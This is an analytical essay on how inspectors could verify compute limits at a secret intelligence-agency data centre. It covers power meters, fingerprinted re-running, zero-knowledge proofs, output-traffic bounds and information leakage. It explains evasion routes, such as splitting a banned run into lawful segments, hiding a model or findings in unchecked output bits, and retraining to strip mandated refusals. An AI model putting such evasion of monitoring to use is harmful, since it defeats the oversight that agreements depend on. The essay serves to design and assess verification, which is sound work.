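Power meters give a rough check on a site's total computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) is the most direct attempt to calculate how much hidden work they could miss. If inspectors know only the total power and the number format of the declared work, the paper puts the worst case at 116% of the site's declared capacity, because the owner can choose a format for the hidden work that uses less energy per operation. If inspectors also re-run the declared work and measure its energy use, the figure falls to 34%. That estimate assumes the inspectors'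 hardware differs only slightly from the site's, but the paper does not measure the difference. Under the paper's tightest assumptions, the figure is 5.9%, which would be low enough for a site with 100,000 H100s and a ban at 10^27 FLOP but is almost 19 times too high for the agency's 5,000 chips and a ban at 10^24 FLOP.

### Fingerprints and re-running

Declared work is the largest entry in the account, so inspectors need a way to test it without repeating all of it. Yonadav Shavit proposed one in 2023, and later schemes, including Scher and Thiergart's, build on it. In outline:

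1. While the chips work, a protected component regularly calculates a fingerprint of the model's parameters and stores it where the owner cannot alter it. The fingerprint does not reveal the model, but it commits the owner to that version of it.
2. The owner keeps the full files: the saved models, the code and the data in the order the chips used it.
3. Inspectors later choose segments of the work at random. A segment is the work between one fingerprint and the next.
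4. The owner produces the files for those segments, and a computer checks that they match the first fingerprint.
5. The computer re-runs each segment and compares its result with the second fingerprint.

The owner has to commit before it learns which segments the inspectors will choose, so it cannot prepare good files for those alone. If a share p of the segments is false and inspectors test k of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

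1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of segments are false, 300 samples give a 95% chance of catching at least one. The number of samples needed depends on the share of records that are false, whatever the size of the site. A banned run takes up a smaller share of a larger data centre, so it is harder to catch there. At the agency's site it could occupy only 0.3% of the year, and inspectors would need about 950 samples for the same confidence.

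Re-running the segments still takes little computing. If each segment is one chip-hour of work, eight H100s could re-run all 950 in five days. Large models need more equipment because the computer has to hold the whole model in memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, re-running any part of the ordinary training of a 405-billion-parameter model would take at least 81 H100s for memory alone.

An agency could keep accurate records and still hide a banned training run by splitting it into ten lawful ones, each starting from the model that the previous one produced. Inspectors who re-ran any of the ten would get the recorded result. They would notice the banned run only if the rules required every run to start from random numbers or from a registered model, which would let them add up all the training behind each model. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of recognising code and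 data that an owner has designed to fool partial re-running.

Re-running also happens after the fact. The agency could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 56 hours, long before anyone picked a segment to re-run. Daley argues that a regime that finds a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. The scheme therefore relies on deterrence. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, assumes a state that will exploit any gap in monitoring but will comply when it expects to be caught, which seems the right assumption.

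### Results that differ by a rounding error

An honest re-run can produce a slightly different answer. Computers round after each addition, and chips that share a long sum may add its parts in a different order the second time. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds back to 1,000 both times. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Even the smallest difference gives the model a completely different fingerprint.

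Allowing small differences leaves some room for cheating, but inspectors who allow none will quickly accumulate false alarms. If one honest segment in 1,000 fails to reproduce, inspectors who test 950 segments would accuse an innocent agency 61% of the time.

Cankaya found that modern inference software avoids most of this problem. Its results look random only to outsiders who do not know the exact set-up. Someone with the right details about the hardware and software can reproduce the results to the last bit, provided that the software does not use certain functions whose order of addition varies from run to run. Cankaya also reproduced results across several Nvidia chip models by imitating them in software, so inspectors do not need identical chips. The rounding errors can then be used as evidence of which kind of set-up did the work.

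These experiments covered inference, whereas a large training run spreads its sums over many more chips. An agency would also have to disclose its exact set-up to whoever re-runs the computation.

### Who re-runs secret code

A rival has no reason to believe the result if the agency re-runs secret work on its own computers, but letting the rival's inspectors re-run it would give them the model, the data and the code.

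The agency cannot withhold its most sensitive jobs from inspectors. If it could refuse to show 1% of its segments, it could hide a banned run in that 1%. Inspectors would therefore have to add every refused segment to the unexplained remainder, and the agency can leave only 0.3% of its time there. The same rule would apply to work unrelated to AI. A weapons laboratory that simulated nuclear explosions on monitored chips would have to either submit the simulations for re-running or have them counted toward the remainder.

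Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified and that can run computations without exposing the inputs. Ordinary data centres would contain simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware, and the jointly verified one would do the confidential analysis. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) explains that both sides agree on a program, which runs on one side's private data, and the other side sees only the result.

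For the agency's 5,000 chips, the process might go like this:

1. The two governments choose a small set of computers, take random samples apart to look for hidden functions, and install software that both have read.
2. They put the computers in a shielded room and close it with seals from both sides.
3. Agency staff bring in encrypted files for the segments that the inspectors have picked.
4. The computers check the files against the stored fingerprints, re-run the segments and erase the files.
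5. The room sends out one line per segment, "match" or "no match".

The computers would have held secret data and could never leave the room, so authenticating them would be as hard as authenticating warhead equipment. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper from June 2026, describes a design meant to avoid the need for any chip that both sides trust. Several computers repeat the same work and check each other, with physical monitoring around them. The inspecting side receives only signed fingerprints, and the inspected side keeps the readable data until someone challenges it.

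Harack and colleagues consider putting the jointly verified data centre in a neutral location. Companies might accept this, but an intelligence agency is unlikely to send its intercepts abroad, even encrypted. It would probably want the data centre inside its own building, despite the risk of tampering.

A rival would learn nothing new from a "match", but after a mismatch it would want to know whether the cause was a banned run, a faulty chip or a lost file, and the agency might be unable to explain without revealing the work. The two governments would need to agree in advance on a procedure for mismatches, such as taking a second sample from the same job.

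The stored files are also a risk. A 100-billion-parameter model in training takes up about 1.6 terabytes, so saving it every hour for a year would fill 14,000 terabytes. Inference records are much smaller. A billion tokens a day, at 17 bits each, take up about 2 gigabytes. But these records would include every question the agency's analysts had asked, which would make them extremely valuable to a spy. Some agencies are also legally required to delete certain data, which would conflict with keeping it for inspectors.

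### Controlling what leaves the chips

Inspectors could also focus on the results of hidden work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a cluster, for later checking in a confidential facility. Inspectors would not have to trust the chips that do the work.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* adds a way to limit how much information a cheating operator could secretly send out. All traffic passes through a device owned by the inspecting side, which records commitments to the encrypted data. From time to time, the operator must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted a randomly chosen output. A better prediction leaves less room for hidden information in that output.

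Checking a cluster's output could greatly slow an operator trying to smuggle out a model. A 100-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter is 8×10^11 bits. If the cluster sends out a billion tokens a day and nobody checks them, the operator could hide the whole model in the traffic within 47 days. If checks leave only 0.01 bits of each token unexplained, smuggling it out would take about 219 years.

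However, an agency might not need to take the model out. The same 0.01 bits per token add up to 1.25 megabytes a day, enough for several hundred pages of text. If the agency had secretly trained a banned model to find weaknesses in a rival's networks, it could leave the model on the chips and send out only the findings. The method is therefore much better at stopping a banned model from spreading than at stopping its owner from using it.

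### Six layers at a secret site

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, which they consider largely independent, because they do not expect any single technique to be reliable enough. A full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it could expose a banned run | Main difficulty at a secret site |
|---|---|---|
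| Security features in the chips | The chips log what they run, for confidential analysis | The agency has to trust hardware that a rival has helped to vet |
| Network taps | Devices compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | The traffic contains the model and data |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Re-run work has to add up to the total that the sensors suggest | The re-running needs a trusted cluster |
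| Whistleblower programmes | A member of staff reports the run | Reporting classified work to foreigners is normally a crime |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | Staff may refuse to discuss their work |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal the run | The accuser may not want to reveal its evidence |

The value of using several verification layers depends on how independently they fail. If three layers each miss half of all violations, together they miss one in eight when their failures are unrelated, but may miss half when they fail for the same reason.

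The layers' failures are probably more correlated at an intelligence agency than at a company. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. An agency chooses its staff for loyalty, tells as few people as possible about each project, and employs security officers to catch leakers and foreign spies. These precautions would weaken the last three layers, which are the only ones available without new technology. The network taps and sensors would probably both rely on one trusted cluster, so tampering with it could defeat two layers at once.

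### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof, the idea behind the neutron test for warheads, would let the agency keep its code secret. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists three properties such a proof needs. An honest prover can convince the inspector of a true statement, a dishonest prover cannot convince the inspector of a false statement, and the inspector learns only whether the statement is true.

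For a neural network, the agency first commits to the model's parameters with a kind of fingerprint. Software then expresses the network's arithmetic as a huge set of equations. The proof shows that the agency knows numbers that satisfy all of them. This usually involves testing combinations of the equations at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail. In the most common design, the zk-SNARK, the proof is short and an inspector can check it without repeating the computation.

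The protocol in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) prevents a developer from substituting different parameters, changing the declared design, or claiming a score that the committed model does not reach on a public test. An auditor would learn nothing more about the parameters. But the proof covers only the model that the developer chooses to present, and gives no evidence about a second model that the developer has not disclosed. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace re-running computations when inspectors account for chip-hours, but inspectors would still need physical checks to know how many chip-hours there were.

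The main obstacle is that proving a computation takes far more work than doing it. In *zkGPT*, presented in 2025, Qu, Sun and colleagues complain of the "tremendous overhead" of earlier methods. Their own system takes under 25 seconds to prove that GPT-2, a 2019 language model with about 100 million parameters in its smallest version, produced a given result. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Proofs of training are less advanced. Kaizen, also from 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Training a large language model takes hundreds of thousands of steps, each on millions of tokens.

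The zkLLM result gives a rough estimate of how far proof systems are from handling frontier training. If the pass covered 2,000 tokens, the system proved about 6×10^10 operations a second on one chip. An H100 at half its peak speed performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly 17,000 times as many. At zkLLM's rate, a single chip would take more than 500,000 years to prove a training run of 10^24 FLOP, even if training were no harder to prove than inference. Frontier runs in late 2026 are probably over a hundred times larger.

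Sampling would greatly reduce the computation needed for proofs. Even so, proving only the 950 chip-hours that inspectors had picked would take about 16 million chip-hours, over a third of what the agency's 5,000 chips can do in a year. That is far too much to be practical, but a hundredfold reduction would make it tolerable. The agency would also need to include the chips that produced the proofs in its account, or it could claim that a banned run was proof-making. MIRI's system overview proposes re-running for now, with a switch to zero-knowledge proofs only "if and when they become viable".

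### How much the answers reveal

Even a perfect proof reveals its conclusion, and many conclusions together can reveal much more. Filterability is meant to solve this problem. Daley refers to recent work that measured leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks and found ways to reduce it. He gives no figures and warns that success in such tasks does not show that a whole monitoring system could keep secrets from a hostile state.

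*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) quantifies the leakage from one kind of inspection. An AI auditor runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that hides data from the computer's owner and outsiders. The auditor reads the secret material, answers true-or-false questions about it and signs the answers. A limit on the number of questions prevents a malicious inspector from extracting more than about 80 bits per session.

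Eighty bits is a tiny fraction of any document, but it can convey an important fact. Forty-nine bits can identify any square metre on Earth, so one session could in principle reveal the location of a hidden site. Four sessions could reveal a 256-bit encryption key. The limit would therefore protect a model or an archive of intercepts much better than a short secret. Negotiators could reduce the danger by writing the permitted questions into the agreement, so that an inspector could not invent new ones to narrow down an answer.

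The prototype has so far been tested on material from academic conferences, which is an easy test. One version sends some of the data to the company that runs the AI model, which would rule that version out for classified work. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the sealed environments in existing AI chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

Refusing to answer a question can also reveal information. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) finds that a record of questions and accurate answers can gradually disclose a lot about a hidden fact. The paper recommends measuring the total disclosure, including what an observer learns when one side breaks off. If the agency answered every question about translation but stopped at one about submarines, the rival would learn something from the refusal.

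### Rules about size and rules about purpose

All these methods work best when a computer can decide whether a rule has been broken, which is much easier for some rules than for others.

| Rule | What a computer could check without showing anyone the work | What a person would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10^24 FLOP | Whether the operations add up to less | Nothing |
| Only registered models may run | Whether each model's fingerprint is on the register | Which models belong on it |
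| Every model must pass a safety test | The score | Whether the test measures the danger |
| No training on listed weapons data | Whether any listed file is in the data | Whether other files serve the same purpose |
| No design of new weapons | Very little | What a simulation or a set of questions is for |
| No mass surveillance | Whether the people searched for are on an approved list | Who approved the list, and how many people are too many |

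An aircraft engineer and a missile engineer can ask a model the same question about airflow at high speed, so an inspector who reads the question may still not be able to tell whether the person asking it is building a weapon. The inspector would need to know what project the question was for, and the agency wants to hide that.

The forum post *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession* is more optimistic. It describes a hypothetical government that claims to watch only suspects named in warrants. A suitable device could confirm the targeting criteria without revealing operations or sources, and the post argues that refusing the device would reveal that the government's claim was false.

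This works to the extent that the rule can be written as a comparison of two lists. But the government that runs the surveillance also issues the warrants, so a foreign inspector would learn only that the government was following its own warrants. The argument about refusal also assumes that the check carries no significant risk. An agency that has read about 80-bit leaks and rigged processors could refuse because it fears them, even if it has not run a banned computation.

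An AI auditor might be able to judge a computation's purpose when no fixed program could. Scher and Thiergart think an AI system trusted by both sides could confirm complex facts without revealing anything else, but only if the technology develops favourably. Each government would have to believe that the other had not trained the auditor to favour its own side, and that the agency being audited had not filled its files with misleading documents.

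There may be mathematical limits as well. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers conclusions drawn from private evidence, such as an assessment from medical records of whether an employee is fit for work. Ideally, checking such a conclusion would be quick and reveal nothing about the evidence. The paper cites earlier results that limit quick checking when a computation relies on answers from an outside source, even without a privacy requirement. Deciding what a weapons programme is for would similarly depend on expert opinion, which nobody has reduced to equations.

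Negotiators could avoid some of these judgments by controlling the model instead of its use. Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI systems that refuse to help break international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems with a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. An agreement could require agencies to run only registered models that have these refusals. Inspectors would compare each model's fingerprint with the registered one, without seeing any questions or answers. Any further training to remove the refusals would change the fingerprint.

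Armed forces may object more to giving a rival a say in what their AI models refuse than to admitting inspectors. The Pentagon reportedly wanted a version of OpenAI's technology that rarely refused. A model would also have to recognise a forbidden purpose from the user's questions, and an analyst who wanted help with a missile could ask about an aircraft instead.
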